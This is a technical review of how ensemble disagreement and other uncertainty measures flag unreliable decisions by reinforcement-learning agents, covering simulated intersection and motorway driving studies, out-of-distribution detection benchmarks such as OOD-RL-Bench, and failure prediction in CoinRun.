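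The original paper attributes the collision in the example to the ensemble. *Learning When To Drive in Uncertain Scenarios* (Tram, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of the three researchers, instead attributes it to the single deep Q-network and reports that the ensemble's uncertainty rose in the same scenario. The difference matters because a warning before the ensemble's own mistake is better evidence that the flag works than a warning in a situation where a different agent failed.

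### Were the flagged situations rare?

Hoel and colleagues attribute the high uncertainty before collisions to sparse updates, but they report neither visit counts nor update counts for the flagged states. They infer that the states were rare from the agent's poor performance and high uncertainty in them, then use rarity to explain both.

A rough estimate suggests that the example was not extremely rare. If a particular kind of situation occurred in one episode in 5,000, there would be a 2% chance of finding it among 100 random test episodes. If it occurred in one in 100, the agent would have met it about 750 times in training, assuming 40 decisions per episode and three million steps. However, there may be hundreds of kinds of dangerous situation, each very rare, in which case a sample of 100 episodes would quite likely contain one of them. Pseudo-counts for the flagged states could distinguish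 between these cases.

Unpredictable drivers are another possible cause. Suppose the agent has to commit to crossing before it can tell whether an approaching car will stop. If the car stops a quarter of the time, the return is +1 in those cases and −1 in the rest, with a variance of 0.75. In the tabular model with a step size of 0.1 and independent draws, the ensemble's standard deviation would stay at about 0.2 around a mean of −0.5, however often the situation occurred. The coefficient would be 0.4 in absolute value, twice the threshold. The step size of a real network isn't comparable, so the size of this effect at the intersection is unknown, but a common situation with an unpredictable outcome could well trigger the alarm.

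Later work also presents the explanation more cautiously. The 2020 paper states it as a fact. A year later, Hoel, Wolff and Laine write in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* that they "hypothesize" it, and Hoel (2021) uses the same word in *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning*.

### When the average value is close to zero

The coefficient of variation depends on the mean as well as on the disagreement. Here is what happens if the standard deviation stays at 0.04 while the mean Q-value changes:

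| Mean Q-value | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| −0.8 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A safe crossing has a value close to 1 and a certain crash has a value of −1. If the networks start to predict a crash, their mean has to fall towards −1 and will usually pass near zero on the way. The coefficient then rises sharply even if the networks disagree no more than before. In Tram's plot of the last three seconds before the collision, the axis for the coefficient extends to 1.5. A rise on that scale could come from more disagreement, a lower mean or both, and the coefficient alone isn't enough to determine which.

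A low mean may be a good reason to brake, so this property could make the alarm safer. But a low mean indicates danger, and an agent can recognise danger because it has trained on it a lot. Such alarms would mislead an engineer looking for gaps in the training data.

The formula as printed also has a problem with negative means. They make the coefficient negative, so it always passes the test, and an agent that expects to crash whatever it does would never use the fallback. An implementation can avoid this by taking the absolute value, but the coefficient still returns to 0.05 when the networks confidently predict a crash.

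The example of the car at 20 metres per second is less open to this objection. The networks predicted a safe crossing, so the mean for "take way" was probably well above zero. With a mean of 0.8, the standard deviation would have to be at least 0.16 to exceed the threshold, about four times its value at the typical coefficient of 0.05. The disagreement between the networks had therefore probably increased, though in a situation the agent had never seen.

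### How hard the fallback can brake

The fallback action can brake harder than the normal limits allow, an advantage unrelated to detecting uncertainty. At 10 metres per second, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² stops within 5 metres. Under the normal limits, the car takes a second to build up to 5 m/s² and stops after about 15 metres. The fallback can therefore start about 10 metres later, which is one second of driving or four decisions, and still stop the car at the same point.

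Hoel and colleagues compare the agent that has this fallback with the same agent without the threshold and with the single deep Q-network, neither of which can brake as hard. Any alarm that made the car brake hard near the intersection might have prevented some of the collisions, including one based on a simple forecast of where the cars will be in two seconds. A fairer comparison would give every agent the same emergency brake and change only what triggers it.

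A poor fallback can also make a good uncertainty measure look bad. *Centaur* (2025) compared several uncertainty measures in a driving system whose network plans the car's path directly from sensor data. It tested each measure at identifying scenes in which the planner would fail and at triggering a cautious fallback path. The fallback lowered the overall driving score with every measure. The measure that best identified failures triggered the fallback most often, so it got a lower driving score than a less accurate one. Because scores after an intervention depend on how good the intervention is, they can make a measure look better or worse than it is, as the two studies show.

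Testing the alarm itself would mean switching off the fallback, letting the agent drive, and recording whether its uncertain decisions were worse than its confident ones. In the intersection study, one would count how many decisions with uncertainty above 0.2 led to a collision and how many collisions happened without a warning.

### A truck on a motorway

The earlier motorway study by Hoel and colleagues avoids the problem with the brakes, because the ordinary deep Q-network in the comparison could brake as hard as the fallback. The agent drives a 16-metre truck with a trailer on a three-lane, one-way motorway among 25 cars, whose preferred speeds range from 15 to 35 m/s. Once a second it chooses one of ten actions. Nine combine a small change in speed, or none, with staying in the lane or moving left or right. The tenth is to brake at 4 m/s², which is also the fallback.

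The coefficient of variation settled at around 0.01 after about four million steps, and the researchers set the threshold at 0.02. This threshold isn't comparable with the intersection's 0.2, because adding a constant reward to every step would change the coefficient without changing what the agent has learned. The truck earns up to 1 per step, so its mean return could be, say, 80, and a coefficient of 0.02 would then be a standard deviation of 1.6.

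The trained ensemble had no collisions in its 100 ordinary test episodes, so there were no mistakes to detect in familiar traffic. Hoel and colleagues instead tested it in three kinds of situation that never occurred in training.

In the first, a vehicle came towards the truck. The coefficient was above 0.2, at least ten times the threshold.

In the second, a vehicle was stopped in the truck's lane 300 metres ahead, and slower cars blocked the lane beside it. Both agents at first preferred to keep going at 25 metres per second. The deep Q-network braked too late and hit the stopped vehicle. The ensemble's coefficient exceeded the threshold as soon as the vehicle came within the sensors' 200-metre range, and the truck braked hard and stopped in time. Timing was essential because stopping from that speed takes about 78 metres at 4 m/s² but more than 300 at the gentler rate of 1 m/s².

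In the third situation, a slow vehicle ahead gave the truck a reason to overtake, but a car was approaching from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second. The networks gave changing lanes the highest value, but with a coefficient above 0.025. Staying in the lane and braking gently had a coefficient of about 0.015, so the truck did that and changed lanes after the car had passed. The agent did not need the fallback, because estimating uncertainty for each action separately allowed it to choose a less uncertain action.

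The margin in the last case was small, and a spread computed from only ten networks is a rough estimate. If a very large ensemble gave a coefficient of exactly 0.025 and the networks' values followed a Gaussian distribution, about a quarter of ten-member ensembles would give less than 0.02 and allow the lane change. A few successful examples can illustrate the method, but they can't establish how often it works.

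All three tests used unseen states, so they are evidence that prior functions keep the networks' predictions different where data is missing, but not that uncertainty stays high in rare states.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* fixes several of these problems. Its measure of epistemic uncertainty, the variance of the ensemble members' mean returns, does not grow when the average of those returns is near zero. The method estimates aleatoric uncertainty separately and gives it its own threshold. When either uncertainty exceeds its threshold, the truck stops before the intersection if it can do so within its normal braking limit of 3 m/s². Otherwise, it does what the agent recommends.

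The task is again to cross an intersection, but in a 12-metre truck and with buildings or other objects blocking the view. The truck starts 200 metres away. Cars arrive at random, and some turn off before they reach the truck's path. All the cars ignore the truck, so collisions are more likely than on a real road. The researchers trained five agents of each type for three million steps and tested each on the same 1,000 new episodes. The table lists results for dense traffic with the same range of speeds as in training. The limits apply to standard deviations, and crossing earns a reward of 10.

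| Agent | Aleatoric limit | Epistemic limit | Collisions | Mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single deep Q-network | none | none | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ensemble with quantiles | none | none | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ensemble with quantiles | 1.5 | none | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Ensemble with quantiles | 1.0 | none | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Ensemble with quantiles | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

The aleatoric limit of 1.5 prevented two thirds of the ensemble's collisions. In those situations, the agent had learned in training that crossing might end badly but would have crossed anyway, so an alarm based only on disagreement among the ensemble members is unlikely to catch them. In a second scenario with sparse traffic, even a well-trained agent crashed in about 11% of episodes, because it had learned that driving past the blocked view at full speed gave a higher return on average.

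The last row is the best evidence so far for the third claim, that remaining epistemic uncertainty can flag unreliable decisions in familiar traffic. Adding the epistemic limit removed the remaining 0.3% of collisions and made the average crossing only 1.7 seconds longer, which is within the variation between training runs. Removing those collisions with a stricter aleatoric limit instead added almost 24 seconds. However, the study did not test aleatoric limits between 1.0 and 1.5, one of which might have removed the last collisions with a much shorter delay.

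The collision counts are also small, since a rate of 0.3% amounts to about 15 collisions across the five agents. Hoel, Wolff and Laine describe the situations as "rare edge cases", but again do not report how often the agents had met them. An alarm that stopped the truck at random would also prevent some collisions. The short delay suggests that the tested alarm was better than random, but a direct comparison is needed to confirm this.

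In a separate test, the truck started close to the intersection with a clear view, moving at 7 metres per second. The researchers gradually raised the maximum speed of the other cars from 15 to 25 metres per second. Collisions increased considerably when there was no limit on epistemic uncertainty. With a strict limit, they fell to almost zero, but more and more trucks failed to cross within the 100 seconds allowed. In one example, a car approached at 23 metres per second, and the alarm prevented a crash.

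The fall in collisions has to be weighed against the waiting, because a truck that always waits never crashes. If crashes would occur in 5% of episodes and the alarm stops the truck in half of all episodes, at most one stop in ten prevents a crash. That may be acceptable for safety, but an engineer using the same alarm to search for edge cases would have to look through at least nine harmless scenes for each dangerous one.

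Collisions also fell slightly at 15 metres per second, a speed the agent knew from training. This result led the researchers to propose their hypothesis about seldom-seen situations. But the truck's starting position and speed in this test differed from those in training. A trained agent may pass the same spot at 7 metres per second often or hardly ever, so without visit counts it is hard to say how familiar these episodes were.

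The weight β of the prior functions had little effect on ordinary driving but strongly affected detection. When it was too small, the networks agreed even about unfamiliar speeds. It would be hard for the trainable networks to cancel the priors if the weight were too large. The researchers chose β = 300 for returns of up to 10. Relative to the largest return, this is 30 times the weight in the intersection study and about 60 times that in the motorway study, though the comparison is rough because the networks also differ in size. Anyone who uses the method on a new task has to find a suitable weight, and one that triggers the alarm in a known test case may not work for rare situations that nobody has thought of.

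The more reliable agents took longer to train. On a desktop computer, training took 12 hours for the single deep Q-network, 72 for the ensemble of ten and 96 for the ensemble with quantiles.

### What other groups have found

No published replication of the intersection study seems to have counted visits to the flagged states. Counting them would not be difficult, because Hoel, Wolff and Laine released the code for the motorway study and for *Ensemble Quantile Networks*. A researcher could retrain the agent, record pseudo-counts, and compare them with the variance.

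Later driving studies have tested related ideas on a larger scale. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) estimated uncertainty with dropout in 113,000 simulated drives and sorted the drives by uncertainty into ten equal groups. The share of drives that ended in a collision, off the road or without reaching the goal rose with each group, from 1.01% in the least uncertain to 14.96% in the most uncertain. A simple conversion fitted on 1,000 training maps turned the uncertainty estimates into failure probabilities, which were off by 1.4 percentage points on average on 10,000 new maps.

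This is much stronger statistical evidence that uncertainty predicts failure than a handful of prevented collisions. However, about 85% of the drives in the most uncertain group still succeeded. The result also doesn't support the idea that uncertainty predicts failure because the states are rare, since uncertainty from dropout at a fixed rate does not fall when the same data is repeated. Such a measure may instead predict failure because some traffic is difficult, no matter how often the agent has practised it.

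Other researchers use uncertainty to decide when a learned policy should control the car. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, combine a learned policy with a conventional, rule-based one. The learned policy takes over only if the rule-based one seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, try to identify a learned policy's unreliable decisions and protect the car against them. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses ensemble disagreement to determine when an agent gets advice during training.

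A false alarm does much less harm when a competent conventional driver is in charge by default. If the learned policy's uncertainty estimate is needlessly high, the car drives as it would have without that policy. At the simulated intersection, a false alarm makes the car brake as hard as tyres normally allow, which could cause an accident with a vehicle behind. A missed alarm is dangerous in both designs.

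### Tests on physical vehicles

Almost all the evidence for flagging uncertain driving decisions comes from simulation. Hoel lists this as a limitation of all the methods in the 2021 thesis, and in 2024 Tram still described tests in real traffic as future work. A simulated car receives exact positions and speeds, but a real car's sensors are noisy, so the real car's inputs may look unfamiliar even in ordinary traffic. Hoel, Wolff and Laine mention sensor noise as a topic for later study.

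*Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem that more training data does not always improve a learned driving policy. Its method uses confidence estimates to ensure that the car drives at least as well as its default policy at every stage of learning, including in rare cases. Cao, Jiang and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on an experimental car, which they also demonstrated at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. In their tests, the method matched or outperformed the default policy. This is evidence that confidence estimates can be useful on a real vehicle, but driving performance is an indirect measure of whether they identify the right situations.

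In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a real one-tenth-scale car, without a simulator, to drive a figure-eight course over rough ground as fast as possible. An ensemble predicted the distribution of returns, and the agent chose actions by the average of the worst outcomes instead of all outcomes. The car's speed limit started low and rose only as the networks predicted with confidence that higher speeds were safe.

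Disagreement between the networks makes such an agent more careful. Suppose one network predicts a 20% chance of rolling over, with a return of 0, and otherwise a return of 10, while a second network always predicts 10. In the combined distribution, the chance of rolling over is 10%, so the worst tenth of outcomes are all rollovers, with an average return of 0. If the agent instead computed the average of the worst tenth for each network and averaged the two results, it would get 5. The mean return is 9 either way, which barely reflects the danger.

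During training, the physical car failed twice, never at more than 2 metres per second. With a standard learning algorithm, it failed four times, twice above that speed. The car also ended up faster with the new method, at 3.32 instead of 2.92 metres per second. With so few failures, chance could easily explain the difference. The method combines several new components, so the physical test doesn't show how much the uncertainty estimate contributed.

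Stachowicz and Levine tested in simulation whether epistemic uncertainty reduces rollovers, with five training runs of 250,000 steps each. On flat ground, the complete method had 69 rollovers on average, and a version without epistemic uncertainty had 122. On bumpy ground, the averages were 100 and 165. The complete method used an ensemble and an extra training term that made the networks less certain about speeds beyond the current limit. The comparison therefore supports using epistemic uncertainty in general, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ensemble disagreement.

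*RACER* uses uncertainty to guide the car during training and does not list rare or unreliable states, but one of its simulated rollovers is relevant to detecting them. Shortly before the car tipped over, only one network in the ensemble predicted a substantial risk. The mean of the combined prediction remained high, while the average of the worst outcomes fell sharply. An alarm based on the variance of the networks' mean returns, like the one in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, could easily miss such a case. Measuring disagreement separately for the worst outcomes might catch it.

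## Detection benchmarks: disagreement compared with other alarms

The driving studies judged alarms mainly by how many collisions they prevented, but that number also depends on how the fallback action brakes. Detection benchmarks test alarms without a fallback. Researchers introduce a fault, such as a noisy sensor or a stuck engine, at a known moment and check whether a detector's score is higher afterwards than in normal operation. They call such conditions *out-of-distribution* because they differ from the training conditions.

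### How to score a detector

A detector scores each step and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose four normal steps score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four abnormal steps score 4, 5, 7 and 8.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random abnormal step has a higher score than a random normal one. The abnormal step has the higher score in 14 of the 16 possible pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.875. Chance performance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means normal steps tend to have the higher scores.

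The *false-alarm rate at 95% detection* is the share of normal steps that set off the alarm when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal ones. In the small example, the threshold must be just below 4 to catch all four abnormal steps, and one normal step in four then causes a false alarm. This measure depends heavily on the abnormal steps that are hardest to detect. If the abnormal step that scored 4 had scored 0 instead, the AUROC would fall to 0.69, but the false-alarm rate would rise from 25% to 100%.

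The *detection delay* is the number of steps between the start of the fault and the first alarm. It means little without the false-alarm rate, because even an alarm that goes off at random on 5% of steps would sound about 20 steps after a fault on average.

### Comparing the same moments in two episodes

One way to test a detector is to compare its scores before and after a fault in the same episode. A detector that only counted steps would get a perfect AUROC, because every later step has a higher number. Learned models can have a similar problem, since their errors often grow towards the end of an episode or when a robot touches the ground.

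*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) avoids this with a *matched-time* comparison. Each faulty episode has a twin with the same random seed but no fault. If the fault begins at step 166 of 500, the benchmark compares the faulty episode's scores from step 166 onwards with the twin's scores over the same steps. The step counter would then get an AUROC of 0.5.

The size of the problem was measured by scoring fault-free episodes as if a fault had begun at step 166. A detector that measures how fast similar trajectories move apart had an AUROC of 0.812, although there was nothing to detect. Ensemble disagreement and four other detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68. With real faults, the trajectory detector had an AUROC of 0.901 in the comparison within episodes but 0.539 in the matched-time comparison.

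Two episodes compared at the same time step can still differ in other ways. At step 300, a spacecraft with a stuck engine may still be tumbling while one with a working engine has already landed. A detector can score well by responding to this difference without detecting the engine fault itself.

### One spacecraft and nine faults

The agent in *OOD-RL-Bench* is a deep Q-network that lands a spacecraft in a simulator called LunarLander. After 210,000 training steps, it landed reliably. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 normal episodes flown by this agent, then tested each one on 20 episodes per fault.

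Five of the nine faults change only the recorded observations. They add noise, set random readings to zero, shuffle readings in time, shift all readings to a new range, or delay them by up to ten steps. The other four affect the flight itself. One makes an engine command stick, and three enlarge the spacecraft's movements at each step, either suddenly, gradually, or only when the agent fires the main engine.

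The table gives matched-time results, averaged over the nine faults. If an alarm never went off, its delay counts as 334 steps, the time left in the episode.

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic dynamics ensemble | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 0.378 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Unusual patterns over recent steps | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49 |
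| Kernel density | How sparse the normal data is near the state | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of predictions of the next state | 0.720 | 0.642 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing a compressed state | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average state | 0.649 | 0.743 | 109 |
| Trajectory divergence | How fast similar trajectories separate | 0.539 | 0.742 | 262 |
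| Cumulative sum | Build-up of small deviations | 0.495 | 0.806 | 146 |

Ensemble disagreement came fourth on average, just behind a density estimate that uses no neural network, but its results varied widely between faults. Its false-alarm rate was 6% for the fault it detected best and 94% for the one it detected worst. The latter is close to the rate for a detector that can't distinguish faults from normal operation.

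No detector was best for every fault. Time-series features detected noisy, missing and shuffled readings with AUROCs of at least 0.998. The density estimate was best at detecting the stuck engine, with an AUROC of 0.919. The hardest fault to detect occurred only with the main engine, and the best detector for it reached 0.636.

The dynamics ensemble had the best AUROC but also the longest delay. Its alarm threshold was the highest score in a set of normal data, while most other detectors used lower thresholds. Many of its scores were higher than the twin's but still too low to set off the alarm.

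### Six environments and sixty agents

These results come from a single agent, and Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration of the benchmark. In November they published a much larger comparison, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). It covers fifteen detectors and six environments: LunarLander, a two-part arm that has to swing up, three simulated walking robots, and a simplified version of Breakout. It uses ten separately trained agents in each environment to reduce the effect of any one lucky or unlucky training run.

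The researchers chose the severity of each fault before they looked at any detector's results. They excluded a fault from an environment if, for example, its effect did not grow reliably with severity. Four faults qualified in every environment: noisy readings, missing readings, a shift of all readings, and a stuck actuator. The main comparison uses only these four, at five severities each.

| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection | Delay (steps) |
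|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI (the new method) | 0.958 | 0.128 | 11.1 |
| Probabilistic dynamics ensemble | 0.917 | 0.220 | 12.5 |
| Prediction error of a single network | 0.911 | 0.240 | 11.8 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 0.221 | 38.9 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 0.345 | 27.1 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 0.608 | 47.2 |

Disagreement did better than in July but ranked only ninth of fifteen. It probably improved partly because the main comparison leaves out faults that enlarge movements or delay readings. The dynamics ensemble no longer had a long delay, and its threshold, like most of the others, now allowed false alarms on about 5% of normal steps.

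The two studies differ on whether disagreement drifts during normal episodes. In the July study, disagreement appeared to detect faults in episodes that had none, but in the November study it showed no significant effect of this kind. The July result may have been specific to one agent.

ACTI trains one network to predict the next state and another to work backwards from the next state to the current one. It then compares how well the two predictions fit. Removing the backward network left the AUROC about the same and slightly shortened the delay, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the version without it.

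Averaging the score over the last 20 steps helped much more. At the middle severity, it raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040, which is about the size of ACTI's lead over the dynamics ensemble. An engineer could average the ensemble's disagreement in the same way, so some of the gap in the table may come from averaging rather than from what each method measures.

Smoothing suits these tests because the faults last until the end of the episode. At the simulated intersection, a 20-step average would cover five seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres, so the danger could be over before the average rose much.

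### Why prediction error detects more

Both ensembles predict the next state from the current state and the action, but they turn the predictions into scores differently. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the two scores are

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\lVert \hat s^{(m)} - \bar s\,\big\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{prediction error} = \min_{m,k}\big\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s^{(m,k)}\big\rVert^2$$

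Here *ŝ*<sup>(*m*)</sup> is the prediction of network *m*, *s̄* is the average prediction of all *M* networks, and *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> is the actual next state. Each network in the dynamics ensemble predicts a range of possible next states and draws several random samples, *ŝ*<sup>(*m*,*k*)</sup>, from it. The score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the closest sample from any network. It is high only if no network produced a sample near the actual next state, so it is less sensitive to ordinary randomness that the networks have learned to predict.

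The formula for disagreement does not include the actual next state. Suppose a car at 10 metres per second brakes at 5 m/s² for a quarter of a second, and five networks predict a new speed of 8.73, 8.74, 8.75, 8.76 and 8.77. The road is icy, and the car slows only to 9.70. The variance of the predictions is 0.0002, the same as on a dry road. The smallest squared error among the five predictions is 0.86, but would be close to zero on a dry road. Disagreement can rise only later, if the skid takes the car into a situation unlike those in the networks' training data.

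Results for individual faults fit this explanation. The November study also tested faults that qualified only in some environments, including several that change how the world responds to an action:

| Fault | Environment | Disagreement | Error of a single network | Dynamics ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged movements | Two-part arm | 0.587 | 0.868 | 0.948 |
| Enlarged movements | LunarLander | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.790 |
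| Delayed readings | LunarLander | 0.518 | 0.688 | 0.733 |
| Enlarged movements | Breakout | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.727 |

In the first three rows, disagreement performs close to chance. A delayed reading looks ordinary on its own because the spacecraft was in that position a few steps earlier. It is wrong only in relation to the action and the reading that follows. The prediction error of a single network performs much better than the disagreement of an ensemble with five times as many parameters.

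Breakout is an exception. The fault there acts through the observations and probably produces inputs unlike any in the normal data. Disagreement should work well on such inputs.

Disagreement does have the practical advantage of being available before the agent acts. A driving agent can compare the uncertainty of "go" and "give way" before choosing, as the truck did when it put off changing lanes. Prediction error is available only after the action, and only for the action taken.

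### False alarms when faults are rare

Half of the steps in the matched-time tests are abnormal, whereas almost all steps in practice are normal. With so few abnormal steps, even a moderate false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

Suppose one step in 1,000 is abnormal, so a million steps include 1,000 abnormal ones. Ensemble disagreement, set to catch 95% of them, would find 950. At the July false-alarm rate of 0.642, it would also flag about 641,000 normal steps. Only one alarm in 676 would be correct, compared with one in 1,000 for steps picked at random. At four decisions per second, there would be more than two false alarms every second.

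| Detector | False-alarm rate | False alarms per million steps | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, July | 0.642 | 641,000 | 1 in 676 |
| Dynamics ensemble, July | 0.378 | 378,000 | 1 in 398 |
| Disagreement, November | 0.345 | 345,000 | 1 in 364 |
| ACTI, November | 0.128 | 128,000 | 1 in 136 |

The false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. The 5% rate behind the November thresholds is also far too high. Even if the detector caught every abnormal step at that rate, only about one alarm in 50 would be correct.

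The example somewhat understates how well disagreement works as an alarm. The rate of 0.642 is an average that includes faults disagreement can hardly detect, and requiring several high scores in a row would remove some false alarms.

An engineer searching training data for edge cases also doesn't need to find 95% of them. Checking the 100 most uncertain steps may be enough, if many of them are useful. That depends on which steps get the very highest scores, and an AUROC gives little information about those. Suppose 2% of normal steps score higher than every abnormal step, and the other 98% score lower. The AUROC is then 0.98, but none of the 100 most uncertain steps are abnormal.

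### From the agent's own networks to separate models

In both benchmarks, the score is the disagreement within an ensemble that is separate from the agent. This ensemble learns to predict the next state, while the driving ensembles estimate the value of each action. Some earlier studies used the agent's own networks instead, with very mixed results.

In *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues developed an approach they had first proposed in 2019. They trained an agent to land on pads in the upper left of the LunarLander screen, then moved the pads towards the lower right. An ensemble of ten value estimates with randomized prior functions reached an F1 score of up to 0.903 at the largest shift. F1 combines the share of abnormal steps found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The ensemble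 was less reliable for smaller shifts, and dropout did not work reliably. In a grid world, the gap in uncertainty between the familiar layout and a very different one widened during training.

*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) changed the physics of simple control tasks and tested detectors on versions where the trained agent failed. When the pole in the pole-balancing task was made four times as long, the spread of an ensemble's Q-values gave an average AUROC of 0.883 over five trials and 0.993 in the best trial. The average is a more realistic estimate of how a new ensemble would perform. In a second task, pendulum swing-up, the best ensemble result was only 0.619.

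Results were more erratic for agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, which learns only from the current policy's recent experience. In *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022), the AUROC for disagreement among four value networks ranged from 0.17 for a four-legged robot to 0.93 for a swimming one. This range excludes a 0.97 for a walking robot whose agent had barely learned to move. An AUROC of 0.17 means that the four-legged robot's normal states usually had more disagreement than its abnormal ones.

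Poor training may explain part of this. The four-legged robot's ensemble earned a reward of 989, compared with 5,190 for an ordinary agent. Bykovets and colleagues suspect that the members could not learn properly from one another's experience. An ensemble whose members were overlapping parts of one network usually learned much better, and had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.88.

The same study includes a rare test without artificial faults. For four Atari games, the abnormal states came from recordings of advanced levels that the agents had never reached. Disagreement among the value networks gave AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.59, which is close to chance. The ensembles also played these games badly, so a competent ensemble might still recognise a new level.

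Later work used models of the environment. Haider and colleagues introduced the probabilistic dynamics ensemble in 2023, and it outperformed earlier detectors in almost all of their new tests with altered physics, according to *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024).

Nasvytis and colleagues then looked for faults the dynamics ensemble would miss. They kept the amount of noise constant but made the noise at one step depend on the noise at earlier steps, as dirt on a camera lens might. Each step on its own still looked plausible, and the ensemble's average AUROC for such sensor noise was 0.59. Their detector, DEXTER, examines patterns over ten steps and scored between 0.71 and 0.99 on pole balancing and the two-part arm.

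The dynamics ensemble was generally better at detecting severe faults of the usual kind. When a constant error was added to the actions in pole balancing, for example, the ensemble's AUROC was 1.0 and DEXTER's was 0.71. These tests compared steps before and after the fault within an episode, so drift may have affected some of the scores. Still, the ranking of detectors depends on the faults researchers choose to inject.

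### Injected faults and rare training states

Suppose a speeding driver appears in one training episode out of 5,000. Because speeding is not a fault, a benchmark like these would include the episode in its normal data and count an alarm on it as false. Some of disagreement's false alarms could therefore be at rare but normal states, which an engineer looking for edge cases wants to find. Neither benchmark reports how unusual the falsely flagged steps were.

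The normal data, at 30 episodes, is also too small to contain many rare states. An event that occurs once in 5,000 episodes has only a 0.6% chance of appearing in it. The speeding driver would almost certainly be missing from the training data of the benchmark's ensemble, even if the agent had encountered one several times in its own training.

Bykovets and colleagues would count some training states as out-of-distribution. They argue that an agent forgets situations it met early on and now seldom visits, so it should treat them as unfamiliar. These situations are similar to Hoel and colleagues' rare states, but the tests did not include them as a separate group.

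Predicting the next state is also a different problem from estimating the value of an action. Networks that have learned how cars move might all correctly predict that a car at 20 metres per second will move 5 metres before the next decision, while the agent's value networks disagree about whether it is safe to go. Conversely, noise in an unimportant sensor could make the next-state predictions differ widely when the right action is obvious. A benchmark result for one kind of ensemble therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other.

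Five of the nine faults in *OOD-RL-Bench*, and three of the four in the main November comparison, could not have caused a bad decision. The researchers altered the observations after the episode ended, so the agent had acted on the correct ones.

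## Failure-prediction studies: does uncertainty mark bad decisions?

The benchmarks tested whether a detector identifies unusual conditions. An engineer deciding when to distrust an agent needs a warning before bad decisions, whether or not the conditions are unusual. Ensemble disagreement can give such warnings only if unfamiliar states and bad decisions tend to occur together.

### Unfamiliar or wrong

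All four combinations can occur in traffic:

| | Good decision | Bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfamiliar state** | A car at 20 metres per second has just passed the crossing point, and the agent goes. | A car at 20 metres per second is approaching, and the agent goes. |
| **Familiar state** | The road is empty, and the agent goes. | A building blocks the view, and the agent drives past it at full speed. |

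The blocked-view example comes from *Ensemble Quantile Networks*. The truck had often encountered such views in training but still took the risk.

An alarm that responds only to unfamiliarity would go off for both fast cars and stay silent at the blocked view. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them in unfamiliar states. It gets 20 of those 100 wrong, and 10 of the other 900. The error rate is 18 times as high in unfamiliar states, yet a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, used to predict mistakes, would raise 80 false alarms and miss a third of the mistakes. Its AUROC would be 1 for detecting unfamiliar states but 0.79 for detecting mistakes.

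### Predicting a fall into the lava

OATML, a machine learning group at Oxford, used the video game CoinRun to test whether an ensemble's uncertainty predicts fatal mistakes. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past dangers such as lava to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on a few and test it on many others.

The group trained ensembles of five agents on 10 or 200 levels and recorded one attempt at each of 1,000 new levels. Each agent had its own value network, which estimated future reward. The warning score combined the mean of the five estimates with their standard deviation, each with an adjustable weight. The group then checked how well the score predicted a catastrophe in the next step or within the next ten steps.

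With 10 training levels and a one-step horizon, adding the standard deviation to the mean made the score better at predicting catastrophes. It helped less with the ten-step horizon, or after training on 200 levels. This pattern makes sense if disagreement reflects a lack of data. Agents that have seen more levels recognise more of the dangers, and their mean value falls as a danger approaches, so the standard deviation adds less information.

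The timing of these warnings limits their usefulness. A jump can take about five steps to end in the lava, and the agent can't change where it lands once it is in the air. A warning one step before landing is then too late for the agent or a human supervisor to act on. Disagreement therefore helped most when many catastrophes were already unavoidable.

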